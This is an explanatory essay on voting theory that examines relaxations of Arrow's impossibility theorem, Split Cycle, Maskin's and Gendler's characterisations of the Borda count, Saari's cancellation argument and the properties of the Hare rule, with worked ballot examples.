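Arrow's definition of a dictator covers some harmless cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a three-person committee that votes by majority, in which one member has no opinions and always copies the ranking of whoever sits closest. This member is always on the winning side, so counts as a dictator despite having no real influence. But the example works only because the copying limits which profiles can occur. If voters may submit any ballots, a dictator prevails even when everyone else has the opposite preference, which would be unacceptable in a public election.

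Unanimity is also open to some doubt. Two men may both prefer to fight a duel only because they disagree about who is likely to win, with each overestimating his own chances. Voters could likewise support the same candidate for incompatible reasons.

Yet dropping unanimity gains very little, as Murakami showed in 1968 and Wilson in 1972. Their theorem replaces unanimity with the weaker requirement that, for any two candidates x and y, the rule rank x strictly above y for at least one profile. With three or more candidates, every rule that meets this requirement and satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering and independence has either a dictator or an *inverse dictator*, a voter whose strict preferences the social ranking always reverses.

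If we drop this last requirement as well, a rule can produce the same ranking whatever the votes. Holliday and Kelley cite Wilson's analysis of the remaining rules, which divide the candidates into groups and fix the order of the groups in advance. Within each group, one voter is a dictator or an inverse dictator. A group of two candidates is an exception, because majority voting between them cannot produce a cycle. For example, a rule could always put C last and decide between A and B by majority. It would meet every condition except unanimity, because C would come last even if every voter ranked C first. Arrow remarked that only "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" would reject unanimity.

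### Accepting an inconsistent ranking

Arrow first defended the demand for a consistent ranking by arguing that a group's choices should be rational. In 1954 James Buchanan objected that this treats a group as if it were a person. Arrow later gave a different reason, that a group's choice should not depend on the path taken to reach it. Charles Plott made this idea precise in 1973. Suppose a group divides the options into smaller sets, chooses from each set, and then chooses among the options that remain. The choice is *path independent* if every way of dividing the options leads to the same result.

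Plott showed that consistent strict preferences are enough for path independence: if x ranks above y and y above z, then x must rank above z. Ties can be inconsistent, so x may tie with y and y with z while x ranks above z.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that allowing inconsistent ties leads to oligarchy. His theorem applies to three or more candidates and keeps unrestricted domain, unanimity and independence. It also requires the rule to rank or tie every pair of candidates. Every such rule has a group of voters called oligarchs. If all the oligarchs strictly prefer x to y, the rule ranks x above y, and if even one of them does, the rule cannot rank y above x.

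A dictator is an oligarchy of one. At the other extreme, if a rule treats all voters alike, every voter is an oligarch and has a veto, so x ranks above y only if no voter prefers y to x. In the election with 100 voters, for every pair of candidates, some voters prefer one and some prefer the other, so all four candidates tie.

We can relax the ranking further and require only that strict preferences never form a cycle. With m candidates, a rule can achieve this by ranking x above y only if more than (m − 1)/m of the voters prefer x. In a cycle of at most m steps, fewer than 1/m of the voters would disagree with each step, so at least one voter would agree with all of them. That is impossible, because no voter's ranking contains a cycle.

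With four candidates, this rule requires more than three-quarters of the votes, so any 25 of the 100 voters can block a result. The largest majority here is 73, so all four candidates tie again.

Blau and Deb showed in 1977 that such vetoes are hard to avoid. They considered rules that satisfy independence, produce no cycles, treat candidates alike and never penalise a candidate for rising on a ballot. Under any such rule, if we divide the voters into no more blocs than there are candidates, at least one bloc has a veto. With five candidates and a rule that also treats voters alike, any fifth of the electorate can therefore stop one candidate from ranking above another. A small committee might accept this, but in a large election it would usually produce deadlock.

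### Elections that need only a winner

Arrow originally stated independence as a condition on choices. If every voter ranks the available candidates the same way in two profiles, the group must make the same choice from them, whatever the voters think of unavailable candidates. This version addresses the objection that premise 5 asks for too much because most elections need only a winner.

*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) shows that how strong this condition is depends on what officials do with the unavailable candidates. Suppose A and D withdraw after the 100 voters have cast their ballots under the Borda count. Officials could keep the original scores and elect B, who leads C by 188 to 164. Or they could delete A and D from the ballots and count again, and C would win by 53 to 47.

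Arrow's condition on choices is equivalent to independence if officials keep the original ranking, but every voting rule satisfies the condition if they delete names and recount. Two sets of ballots with the same rankings of B and C become identical once the other names are deleted, and any rule gives identical ballots the same result. An election can therefore follow Arrow's advice to delete the name of a candidate who dies after polling day and recount the ballots, without satisfying independence.

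The impossibility returns if we want results to be consistent when different candidates stand. The removal version of independence has a counterpart for winners, which requires that a winning candidate would still have won if some of the others had not stood. In a joke attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a diner violates this condition by choosing apple pie over blueberry, then switching to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry.

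Holliday and Pacuit prove that no voting method can satisfy this condition and also follow majority rule whenever only two candidates stand. The proof resembles the earlier argument about spoilers. Whoever wins in a three-way majority cycle would have lost to one of the others if the third had not stood. The proof works even if the method declares several winners, and it does not require a ranking.

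The problem therefore arises even when an election needs only a winner. The result is narrower than Arrow's theorem in one respect, because it assumes majority rule between two candidates, while Arrow assumed only unanimity and no dictator.

The proof also relies on a profile without a Condorcet winner, which Holliday and Pacuit expect to be unusual. Copeland's method always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. That candidate beats each rival whoever else is standing, so the method can break the condition only when there is no Condorcet winner. The Borda count and the Hare rule break it in the election with 100 voters, where the Borda count elects B and the Hare rule elects A, although the Condorcet winner, C, would beat either in a two-candidate race. The impossibility therefore doesn't justify every failure of these two rules, and their defenders need a separate reason for not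 electing C.

### How much independence has to go

The argument by elimination shows that independence must fail in some cases, but the failures could be slight. In 1987 Nick Baigent proposed a weaker condition that forbids only reversals. If no voter changes their ranking of x and y, the group may go from ranking x above y to a tie, but not to ranking y above x.

Even this requirement gives some voter a veto if the rule must always produce a complete, consistent ranking and respect unanimity. This is Baigent's theorem, as later corrected by Campbell and Kelly, and it applies when there are four or more candidates. A veto here means that whenever that voter prefers x to y, the group cannot rank y above x.

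Only one voter can have such a veto. Suppose voters 1 and 2 both have one. Voter 1 ranks the candidates x, y, z, voter 2 ranks them z, x, y, and everyone else prefers x to y. By unanimity, x ranks above y in the collective ranking, so z must rank below x or above y. But voter 2's veto prevents x from ranking above z, and voter 1's veto prevents z from ranking above y.

A rule that treats all voters alike therefore cannot meet Baigent's condition. All three rules reversed pairs of candidates in the last section. This result shows that any rule that treats voters alike, respects unanimity and always ranks four or more candidates will also reverse some pair without any voter changing their mind about it.

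Relaxing only the ranking leads to vetoes, and relaxing only independence leads to reversals. Holliday and Kelley relax both, using what they call the *advantage-standard model*. The group ranks x above y exactly when

Advantage(x, y) > Standard(x, y).

The advantage of x over y depends only on how voters rank x against y. A natural measure is the margin, the number of voters who prefer x minus the number who prefer y. The advantage of y over x is then minus that margin. The standard depends only on the other information in the ballots and is never negative.

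This rules out reversals. If x ranks above y in one profile, x's advantage is positive and y's is negative. In any other profile where voters rank the pair the same way, y's advantage is still negative, so it cannot exceed the standard. But x may no longer rank above y, because the standard may have risen. Holliday and Kelley compare this to calling a person tall, which depends on who else is in the group. Full independence is the special case in which the standard stays at zero.

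They argue that the standard for ranking one candidate above another has to vary. Suppose two voters rank the candidates A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. The majorities are consistent, and A's one-vote lead over B seems enough to rank A higher. Now suppose the ballots are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, which form a majority cycle. A still leads B by one vote, but that lead can't be enough here because all three candidates are in equivalent positions. If a rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally put A above B, it would also have to put B above C and C above A, which no ranking can do.

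Holliday and Pacuit's voting method, *Split Cycle*, fits this model. It finds every cycle among the majority preferences and identifies the preference with the smallest margin in each, or all of them if several tie for smallest. It then discards these and treats the remaining majority preferences as defeats. Since every cycle loses at least one preference, at least one candidate is always undefeated.

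Suppose seven voters submit these ballots:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The last margin is the smallest, so Split Cycle discards that win. A still defeats B and B still defeats C, so A is the only undefeated candidate. These defeats do not form a ranking, because A does not defeat C.

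Filling the gaps in the ranking would bring the reversals back. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. But if every voter moves B to last place, C beats both rivals and ranks first, although no voter has changed their ranking of A and C. Ranked Pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, accepts majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Holliday and Kelley use a similar example to show that Ranked Pairs fits their model only if it leaves such gaps.

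Holliday and Pacuit base their case for Split Cycle on a condition called *coherent independence*. If x defeats y, x must still defeat y after any change to the ballots that keeps every voter's ranking of x and y the same and otherwise only removes other candidates or shrinks or removes other margins. Such changes cannot create a new cycle or strengthen an old one, so they give no reason to withdraw the defeat. Holliday and Pacuit add five less disputed conditions, such as treating voters and candidates alike and always leaving someone undefeated. Under any rule that meets all six conditions, every defeat is also a defeat under Split Cycle.

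*An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) proves that coherent independence also rules out reversals. Suppose x defeats y in one profile and y defeats x in another, although each voter ranks the two the same way in both. If we remove all the other candidates from both profiles, coherent independence requires both defeats to remain. But the two profiles are now identical, so x and y would have to defeat each other, which is impossible.

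The Borda count, the Hare rule and Copeland's method all allow reversals, so none of them fits the advantage-standard model. If an election doesn't need a complete ranking, these rules give up more independence than necessary. Arrow thought that a group does need one, because some outcome always prevails even if the group declines to compare the options. Holliday and Kelley reply that the group can choose among the undefeated candidates. There may be several, but a complete ranking can also end in a tie for first place.

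Split Cycle does give up path independence. In the election with seven voters, A is the only winner when the group considers all three candidates. But if the group first compares A with B and drops B, neither A nor C defeats the other, so both remain. Holliday and Kelley defend this kind of result by arguing that, while B is running, it would be unfair to let C win without B, whose position is at least as strong. Once B leaves the race, that objection no longer applies. This defence is most persuasive when the group needs a single winner and can recount the ballots if that person withdraws. A committee that has to award first, second and third prizes still needs a ranking.

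## The case for the Borda count

Maskin thinks voters' opinions of a third candidate should sometimes reverse the result between two others, which Split Cycle never allows. In his view, where voters rank the third candidate is evidence of how strongly they feel about the other two, and Arrow's independence condition prevents a voting rule from using it. He proposes a weaker condition that allows this evidence, and proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies both this condition and several others that most voting rules satisfy.

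In the late thirteenth century, the Majorcan philosopher Ramon Llull proposed elections by pairwise contests, a method closer to Copeland's than to the Borda count. Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman and philosopher, described the Borda count in the 1430s. Borda, a French naval engineer, reinvented it in 1770 and set it out in a paper dated 1781.

Borda objected to plurality rule in a paper that *Mathematical derivation of an election system* (1953) presents in English. In his example, eight electors prefer A to B and a larger number prefer B to A. A can still get the most votes because A's opponents split their votes between B and a third candidate.

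### What a third candidate reveals

Maskin's main example has 45 percent of voters ranking three candidates x, z, y and 55 percent ranking them y, x, z. The smaller group then moves z to last place. With 100 voters and Maskin's scale of 3, 2 and 1 points, the scores change as follows:

| Candidate | 45 vote x, z, y and 55 vote y, x, z | 45 vote x, y, z and 55 vote y, x, z |
|---|---|---|
| x | 245 | 245 |
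| y | 210 | 255 |
| z | 145 | 100 |

The winner changes from x to y, although every voter still ranks x and y in the same order. Maskin thinks this is reasonable. In the first profile, the 45 voters prefer either of the other candidates to y, which suggests they see a large difference between x and y. In the second, they rank y just below x, so the difference is probably smaller.

To make this precise, he imagines a spectator who knows nothing that distinguishes the candidates. Each voter gets some utility from each candidate. For any three utility values, the spectator considers every way of assigning them to x, y and z equally likely. Probability theorists call such a distribution *exchangeable*.

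Suppose a voter's three utilities are r, s and t, from highest to lowest, and the voter prefers x to y. There are three possible rankings:

- If the ranking is x, z, y, the gap between x and y is r − t.
- If the ranking is x, y, z, the gap is r − s.
- If the ranking is z, x, y, the gap is s − t.

The gap r − t is larger than either of the others. By exchangeability, any given values of r, s and t are equally likely under all three rankings, so the inequality still holds when we average over all possible values:

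E[gap between x and y | z between them] > E[gap between x and y | z not between them].

With three candidates, the expected utility gap between x and y is exactly twice as large when z is ranked between them. In that case the gap is r − t, the difference between the voter's highest and lowest utilities. The other two rankings that put x above y are x, y, z and z, x, y. These are equally likely and their gaps add up to r − t, so the average gap is half of r − t. The Borda count uses the same ratio, giving x a lead of two points over y when z is between them and one point otherwise. With four or more candidates, the ratios depend on how the utilities are distributed.

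The spectator cannot tell whether the gap is larger when z is above both other candidates or below both, because that depends on whether the middle utility tends to be closer to the highest or the lowest.

Maskin argues that a society choosing a voting rule has no reason to expect the candidate labelled x to be more popular than the one labelled y, because it doesn't yet know who will stand. This is his reply to the objection that in most elections people know a good deal about the candidates, and a spectator could easily tell them apart.

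A simpler approach would be to ask voters how strongly they feel. Maskin rejects this because offering someone a choice between x and y shows which they prefer, but no similar test shows how strongly they prefer it. Choices between lotteries reveal attitudes to risk, which are different from strength of preference. Voters would also have a reason to exaggerate, even with only two candidates. Maskin notes that Arrow's framework also covers economic policy, where strength of preference is central, even though some people think it should not count in political elections.

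### Modified independence and Maskin's theorem

Maskin replaces Arrow's independence condition with *modified independence*. If each voter ranks x and y in the same order in two profiles, and places the same number of candidates between them in both, then the social ranking of x and y must be the same in both.

The Borda count meets this condition because the order of x and y on a ballot, and the number of candidates between them, fix the gap in points between them. The Hare rule and Copeland's method do not meet it. All three rules give a three-way tie on the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB. If the third voter moves C to last place, no voter has changed the order of A and B or the number of candidates between them. But A now has two of the three first choices and beats both rivals by majority, so A wins under the Hare rule and Copeland's method. A and B still tie under the Borda count, with four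 points each.

The Hare rule can also reverse a result in this way. Maskin shows this with a variant of his Republican primary example, in which 40 percent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 25 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Kasich drops out first and Trump wins. If Rubio's supporters move him to last place, Kasich wins in the first round with 60 percent, although Rubio is not between Kasich and Trump on any ballot.

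Besides unrestricted domain, anonymity and neutrality, the theorem uses four other conditions:

- *Modified independence*, as above.
- *Positive responsiveness.* This is May's condition that gaining support against a rival never hurts a candidate and breaks a tie in that candidate's favour. Maskin extends it to three or more candidates, but requires it only when every voter ranks one of the two first, so that even plurality rule satisfies it.
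- *Ranking consistency.* Suppose we divide the voters into groups and the rule gives the same ranking, without ties, for each group. The candidate at the top of that ranking must also come first when all the groups vote together.
- *Continuity.* If x ranks at least level with y in a series of profiles that get closer and closer to some limit, x also ranks at least level with y at the limit.

Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that meets all seven conditions. Unanimity and non-dictatorship are not among the seven because they follow from them.

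Ranking consistency is a mild requirement that the Hare rule, for example, satisfies. If the same candidate drops out first in every group, that candidate also has the fewest first choices overall, and the same reasoning applies to each later round. Maskin argues that nearly all familiar rules meet every condition except modified independence, so this condition distinguishes the Borda count from them.

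None of the seven conditions is redundant. For each one, some other rule meets the remaining six:

| Condition dropped | A rule that meets the others |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Pairwise majority, on profiles where it gives a ranking |
| Modified independence | Plurality rule |
| Anonymity | A Borda count that gives some voters more weight |
| Neutrality | A Borda count that gives one candidate bonus points |
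| Positive responsiveness | A tie between all candidates, whatever the ballots |
| Ranking consistency | A three-candidate rule devised by the mathematician Gabriel Gendler |
| Continuity | A Borda count that breaks certain ties |

Maskin's (2024) lecture slides, *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, present the result as a way out of Arrow's problem, but it is one only for people who accept the weaker condition. Someone who thinks that voters' opinions of z should never affect the choice between x and y still faces the original impossibility.

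### The proof on the ballots of a majority cycle

Maskin illustrates the main idea of his proof with a special case. There are three candidates, x, y and z, and every voter ranks them xyz, yzx or zxy.

1. Suppose a third of the voters submit each ranking. The three candidates are then in equivalent positions, so by neutrality and anonymity x and y must tie, as in the earlier cycle with three voters.
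2. Let p be the share of voters who submit y, z, x. They rank y above x, with z in between, and everyone else ranks x directly above y. By modified independence and anonymity, the order of x and y therefore depends only on p. Since they tie in step 1, they tie whenever p is one third, however the other voters divide between the remaining two rankings.
3. If p is below one third, x has more support than in the tie, so by positive responsiveness x ranks above y. If p is above one third, y ranks above x.
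4. Under the Borda count, x gains one point on y from each voter in the share 1 − p and loses two from each voter in the share p. Its lead per voter is (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p, which is positive exactly when p is below one third.

The rule therefore orders x and y as the Borda count does, and by neutrality the same holds for the other pairs.

On these ballots, modified independence is equivalent to Arrow's independence condition, because a voter's order of x and y determines whether z lies between them. The Borda count therefore satisfies Arrow's independence condition on the same ballots that cause pairwise majority to cycle. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because voters cannot submit the other three rankings.

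When voters can submit any of the six rankings, Maskin starts with the profiles in which x and y have equal Borda scores and breaks each one into simple groups of voters. In some groups, half the voters prefer x to y and half prefer y to x, with the same number of candidates in between. In others, for every voter who ranks one of the two candidates two places above the other, two voters rank them one place apart in the opposite order. Any rule that meets the conditions must give a tie in both kinds of group, by symmetry arguments like those in step 1.

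Maskin must still show that x and y tie when the groups vote together. Ranking consistency applies only to rankings without ties, so he changes a few ballots in each group to put x slightly ahead, and combines the groups. He then does the same with y slightly ahead. As he shrinks these changes, continuity makes a tie the only possible result. Positive responsiveness then implies that when one candidate has a higher Borda score, that candidate ranks higher.

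### Gendler's results

Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, so that the share supporting a candidate can take any value. He leaves open how far the theorem extends to real electorates, which are finite. Gendler answers much of this question, and the answer depends on the number of candidates.

With exactly three candidates, a rule can meet most of Maskin's conditions and still differ from the Borda count. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs one that satisfies unrestricted domain, modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, unanimity and a version of positive responsiveness. The rule sorts ballots into two groups, one containing the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, and the other containing their reversals. To compare x and y, it multiplies x's Borda lead over y within each group by the sum of 2 and that group's share of the electorate,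 then adds the two results. If the total is positive, x ranks above y.

Gendler gives an example with 31 voters in two groups. In the group of 27, 19 voters rank x one place above y and 8 rank y two places above x, so x leads by 19 − 16 = 3 points. In the group of 4, every voter ranks y one place above x, so y leads by 4 points. Under the Borda count, y therefore leads by one point overall. Gendler's rule multiplies x's lead of 3 by 2 + 27/31 and y's lead of 4 by 2 + 4/31. The results are about 8.61 for x and 8.52 for y, so x ranks above y.

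This rule proves that modified independence and equal treatment do not by themselves lead to the Borda count when there are three candidates. Gendler calls the rule pathological, and there is no obvious reason to give ballots more weight because they belong to the larger group. Excluding it requires ranking consistency, which it violates because its multipliers change when separate electorates merge.

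A stronger version of Maskin's theorem holds for four or more candidates. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, modified independence, anonymity, neutrality and unanimity. The proof does not require ranking consistency or continuity, and it covers finite electorates. With finitely many voters, dropping unanimity allows only two other rules: the Borda count in reverse and a permanent tie between all the candidates.

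The proof uses other candidates as links between x and y. Suppose six voters rank four candidates as follows. The last three columns show how many places higher each voter ranks one candidate than another, with a minus sign if the order is reversed.

| Voter | Ranking | x above z | z above y | x above y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, z, w, y | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | x, w, z, y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | z, y, x, w | −2 | 1 | −1 |
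| 4 | y, x, z, w | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | y, z, x, w | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 6 | y, z, x, w | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Three voters prefer x to z, by one, one and two places. The other three prefer z to x by the same distances. A rule that meets modified independence, anonymity and neutrality must therefore rank x and z as tied. It must also rank z and y as tied, for the same reason. In a consistent ranking, x and y must then tie too, even though the distances in favour of x do not match those in favour of y. By modified independence, x and y also tie on any other ballots with the same distances between them.

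Gendler uses such chains to show that the rule must rank two candidates equally whenever their Borda scores are equal. With only three candidates, there are too few possible distances for the method to cover every case.

Maskin's theorem applies only to rules that rank all the candidates, and he leaves open whether a general version holds for rules that only choose a winner. The theorem also excludes ballots with ties, though Maskin expects that allowing them would lead to a Borda count in which tied candidates share the points for their places. Jeremiah Kim proved this for three candidates in 2023.

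### Young's conditions and Saari's cancelling ballots

An older theorem does cover elections that need only a winner. In 1974 the economist Peyton Young proved that the Borda count is the only way of choosing winners that meets four conditions:

- *Neutrality*, as before.
- *Consistency.* If two separate electorates choose one or more of the same candidates, those candidates are the winners when the electorates vote together.
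- *Faithfulness.* If there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins.
- *Cancellation.* If every pairwise contest is a tie, all the candidates tie.

Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, credit Nitzan and Rubinstein with extending the theorem to full rankings in 1981.

The case for the Borda count depends mainly on consistency. Young showed in 1975 that consistency, anonymity and neutrality together leave only *scoring rules*, which give a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. These three conditions already exclude the Hare rule and Copeland's method. Maskin regards consistency as a very strong condition, and his own condition, ranking consistency, is much weaker.

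Cancellation then requires the points to be evenly spaced. Suppose a scoring rule for three candidates gives x points for first place, y for second and z for third, and two voters submit the ballots A, B, C and C, B, A. Every pairwise contest is a tie, so cancellation requires all three candidates to tie. Candidate A gets x + z points and B gets 2y, so y must be halfway between x and z. Faithfulness requires first place to be worth the most, so the rule must be the Borda count.

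The mathematician Donald Saari makes a related argument. He holds that certain groups of ballots are perfectly balanced and should cancel out. A mailing-list reply, *Prof. Saari wrote (9 Mar 2000)*, quotes his favourite example, in which 15 people rank three drinks:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | milk, wine, beer |
| 5 | beer, wine, milk |
| 4 | wine, beer, milk |

Plurality rule ranks milk first and wine last, while pairwise majority gives the opposite ranking. The first two groups rank the drinks in opposite orders, so Saari cancels five ballots from each. This leaves one voter who prefers milk and four who prefer wine, so wine is the natural winner. Plurality rule goes wrong because it counts the cancelled ballots as five votes each for milk and beer and none for wine. The Borda count also ranks wine first, with 19 points to beer's 14 and milk's 12.

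Saari applies the same idea to majority cycles. The ballots A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B place each candidate first, second and third once, so he thinks that they should cancel too. Pairwise majority doesn't treat them this way, because each cycle adds a vote to A's lead over B. An example that goes back to Condorcet shows what a difference this can make:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
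| 1 | A, C, B |
| 29 | B, A, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

In this 81-voter election, A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count elects B, with 109 points to A's 101. The ballots include ten complete cycles of A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and one cycle in the opposite direction. Removing these 33 ballots leaves 28 voters who rank B, A, C and 20 who rank A, B, C. B then has a clear majority, so A's one-vote lead over B came entirely from ballots that Saari considers balanced.

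Defenders of pairwise majority can accept that the three ballots of a cycle tie on their own but still object to discarding them from a larger election. In each of the ten cycles, two of the three voters prefer A to B, and nobody would suggest ignoring these ballots if A and B were the only candidates. Cancelling them because C is also on the ballot lets C influence the choice between A and B, which violates independence. Saari's argument therefore explains why the two methods differ, but it will not persuade someone who accepts independence.

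Young's consistency condition also requires cancelling cycles. If all three candidates tie in one group of voters and B wins in another, B must win when the groups combine. Anyone who objects to cancelling cycles should therefore reject consistency as well.

### The majority favourite can lose

In Maskin's example with 45 and 55 voters, y is the first choice of a majority and still loses to x. This can happen with much larger majorities. Suppose a share p of voters rank y first and x second, and the rest rank x first and y last. With m candidates, y leads x by one point on each ballot in the first group and trails by m − 1 on each of the others. So x wins if (1 − p)(m − 1) is greater than p, or equivalently if p is less than (m − 1)/m. With three candidates, y can lose even if almost two-thirds of voters rank it first. With ten, y can lose even if almost 90 percent do.

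A defender of the Borda count can reply that x is a better compromise. Every voter in Maskin's example ranks x first or second, while 45 percent rank y last. If we measure the strength of a preference by how many places apart a voter ranks x and y, then for every 100 voters, the 45 who prefer x have a total preference of 90, and the 55 who prefer y have a total of 55. Perhaps a majority with a slight preference should not always prevail over a minority with a much stronger one.

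This reply relies on comparing strength of preference between voters. Maskin's spectator compares two possible gaps for the same voter, which does not show that one person's two-place preference matters as much as two other people's one-place preferences combined. Maskin notes that none of his conditions refers to such comparisons, and that they arise only when the conditions are combined. Someone who rejects these comparisons can therefore treat the theorem as a reason to reject one of its conditions.

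Another response is to keep Borda scores but use them to eliminate candidates. Under *Baldwin's rule*, the candidate with the lowest score drops out, officials recalculate the others' scores, and the process repeats until one candidate remains. In Maskin's example, z drops out and y beats x by 55 to 45. Baldwin's rule always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Such a candidate gets more than half the votes in every pairwise contest, so has an above-average score in every round and never comes last. But the rule gives up part of the original case for the Borda count, since Goto and Nakada prove that no rule of this kind satisfies Young's consistency condition in full.

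### Errors about strength of preference

The spectator's inference is about averages and can be wrong for any particular voter. One voter may rank the candidates x, z, y and think all three are nearly equal, while another may rank them x, y, z and love x but despise the other two. The Borda count still gives x a larger lead over y on the first voter's ballot.

These errors would matter less in a large election if they were unrelated, because overestimates for some voters would offset underestimates for others. But all the voters face the same candidates, so the estimates for many of them can be wrong in the same direction. Suppose y and z belong to the same party and have almost identical policies. For the 45 voters who prefer x, the gap between x and y is almost the same whether they rank z just above y or just below. Yet the Borda count treats the first ranking as twice as strong a preference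 for x over y, and in Maskin's example this decides the election.

Maskin answers that society chooses the rule before it knows the candidates, but this only partly meets the objection. It shows that placing z between x and y indicates a larger gap on average across all the elections in which a society might use the rule. In a particular election, voters may know that the inference is wrong but have no way to correct it under the rule. The argument is stronger for a committee that will make many unrelated decisions than for a single presidential election.

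### The score depends on who stands

In Maskin's example, x wins the Borda count only because z is running, even though every voter ranks x above z. If z withdrew and the ballots otherwise stayed the same, y would beat x by 55 to 45.

Maskin says that modified independence prevents spoilers, but this is true only under his narrower definition, in which a spoiler does harm by taking first places. Moving z from last place to first on a ballot never puts z between x and y, so under modified independence it cannot change their order. But z can still change their order when voters place it between x and y, and it is then a spoiler by the usual definition.

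Maskin would reply that when z stands, the ballots reveal something about voters that a choice between x and y would hide. But voters feel the same about x and y whether or not z stands. If the 45 voters' strong preference for x justifies electing x, it also does so in a two-candidate election, where the Borda count elects y. The Borda count's evidence about voters' preferences depends on which candidates stand and how voters rank them. This gives parties a reason to nominate extra candidates, and voters a reason to rank strong rivals last even when they like other candidates less.

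Dropping candidates disrupts the ranking less under the Borda count than under other scoring rules. We can pick any ranking of all the candidates, any ranking of each smaller set of three or more, and any majority result for each pair. According to a course handout by Ratliff, for almost every choice of scoring rules, including plurality, some profile produces all these results at once. The Borda count does not allow this. For instance, it never ranks the Condorcet winner last, whereas plurality rule can.

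In 2016 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a use for the Borda count outside elections, for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. Some theories only rank a person's options, with no measure of how much better one is than another. MacAskill treats each of these theories as a voter, weighted by the person's confidence in it. Strategic voting is not a concern because each theory's ranking is fixed, but the result can still depend on which options the person has. One possible answer is to score every conceivable option, including unavailable ones, so that the ranking stays the same when an option becomes unavailable. This still violates Arrow's independence condition, because the order of two options depends on where the theories rank the others.

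## The case for the Hare rule

Maskin treats a ranking as evidence of how strongly a voter feels about the candidates. Supporters of the Hare rule treat it as instructions to count the ballot for one candidate at a time, starting with the voter's favourite and moving to the next on the list if that candidate is eliminated. They say this matches how people would vote if they could return to the polls after every elimination. The mathematician Woodall (1994) warns in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules* that sensible steps don't guarantee a system with sensible properties.

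The rule is named after Thomas Hare, an English barrister who proposed a system of transferable votes in the 1850s to elect many members of parliament at once, in proportion to their support. Historians usually credit the American architect William Robert Ware with adapting the idea to single-winner elections around 1870. But according to the encyclopedia article *Instant-runoff voting*, Condorcet had already discussed the single-winner rule and shown that it can eliminate the Condorcet winner.

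Australia has used the rule to elect its House of Representatives for more than a century, and Ireland uses it to elect its president. In the United States, 49 jurisdictions had adopted ranked-choice voting in some form by March 2026, according to *Where is ranked choice voting used?* by FairVote, which campaigns for the rule. The count includes six states that use ranked ballots only for military and overseas voters in runoffs, and some cities that fill several seats at once. FairVote's *The 2026 elections and ranked choice voting* (2026) lists 17 places that planned to use ranked-choice voting that year: Alaska, Maine, 12 cities and three counties.

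### One vote at a time

Supporters of the Hare rule argue that it does not waste votes for hopeless candidates. In Maskin's example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, Rubio's presence lets Trump beat Kasich under plurality rule. The Hare rule eliminates Rubio and transfers his 25 percent of the ballots to Kasich, who beats Trump 60 to 40. Rubio's supporters can therefore rank him first without helping Trump, their last choice.

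The winner also has a majority of the ballots still in play in the last round. That majority can be less than half of all the ballots if some voters leave candidates off theirs, as in Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress. But because the winner must beat the other finalist, the rule can't elect a candidate who would lose to every other candidate one on one.

The rule also protects a majority that divides its first choices. If more than half of the voters rank every member of some group of candidates above everyone outside it, someone from the group wins. As long as any member remains, all these ballots count for members of the group. If only one member is left, that candidate has more than half of the ballots and cannot be eliminated. Plurality rule lacks this property because the majority can split its votes, and the Borda count lacks it because even a candidate whom most voters rank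 first can lose.

### Later-no-harm

Supporters also value a property that Woodall calls *later-no-harm*: adding a further choice to a ballot never hurts a candidate already listed on it.

To prove this, suppose a voter lists A and then B, and is deciding whether to add C. Either way, the ballot counts for A until A drops out, and then for B until B drops out. Adding C can affect the count only after both have dropped out, so it can't hurt either of them. The same reasoning works for longer lists, and for several voters if we add their extra choices one ballot at a time. It assumes that officials don't use lower choices to break ties. For the same reason, a further choice can never help a candidate already listed, a property Woodall calls *later-no-help*.

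The Borda count violates later-no-harm because voters can make their first choice lose by ranking a second. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the first three voters list only A, and unlisted candidates get no points, B falls to 4 and A wins.

Copeland's method violates it too, as does every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, if voters may leave candidates off their ballots. Woodall (1997), in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, proves this with a set of ballots like these:

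| Voters | Original ballot | Changed ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A only | A, B, C |
| 3 | B only | B only |
| 3 | C only | C only |
| 2 | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 2 | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| 2 | C, B, A | C, B, A |

If a listed candidate counts as preferred to an unlisted one, the original ballots produce a cycle in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by 7 to 5. The three candidates are in equivalent positions, so suppose a tiny change in the ballots breaks the tie in A's favour. If the three voters who listed only A then add B second and C third, B still beats A by 7 to 5 and now beats C by 8 to 7. B is therefore the Condorcet winner and must replace A. The same argument applies, with the names rotated, if the tie breaks in favour of B or C.

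The philosopher Michael Dummett, who favoured the Borda count, called later-no-harm "quite unreasonable", Woodall reports. The Hare rule protects a voter's first choice by ignoring the second for as long as the first remains. This is attractive to a voter who wants one candidate to win, but it can prevent the group from finding a compromise. The second choices of voters who ranked either finalist first never count, even if nearly all of them chose the same person.

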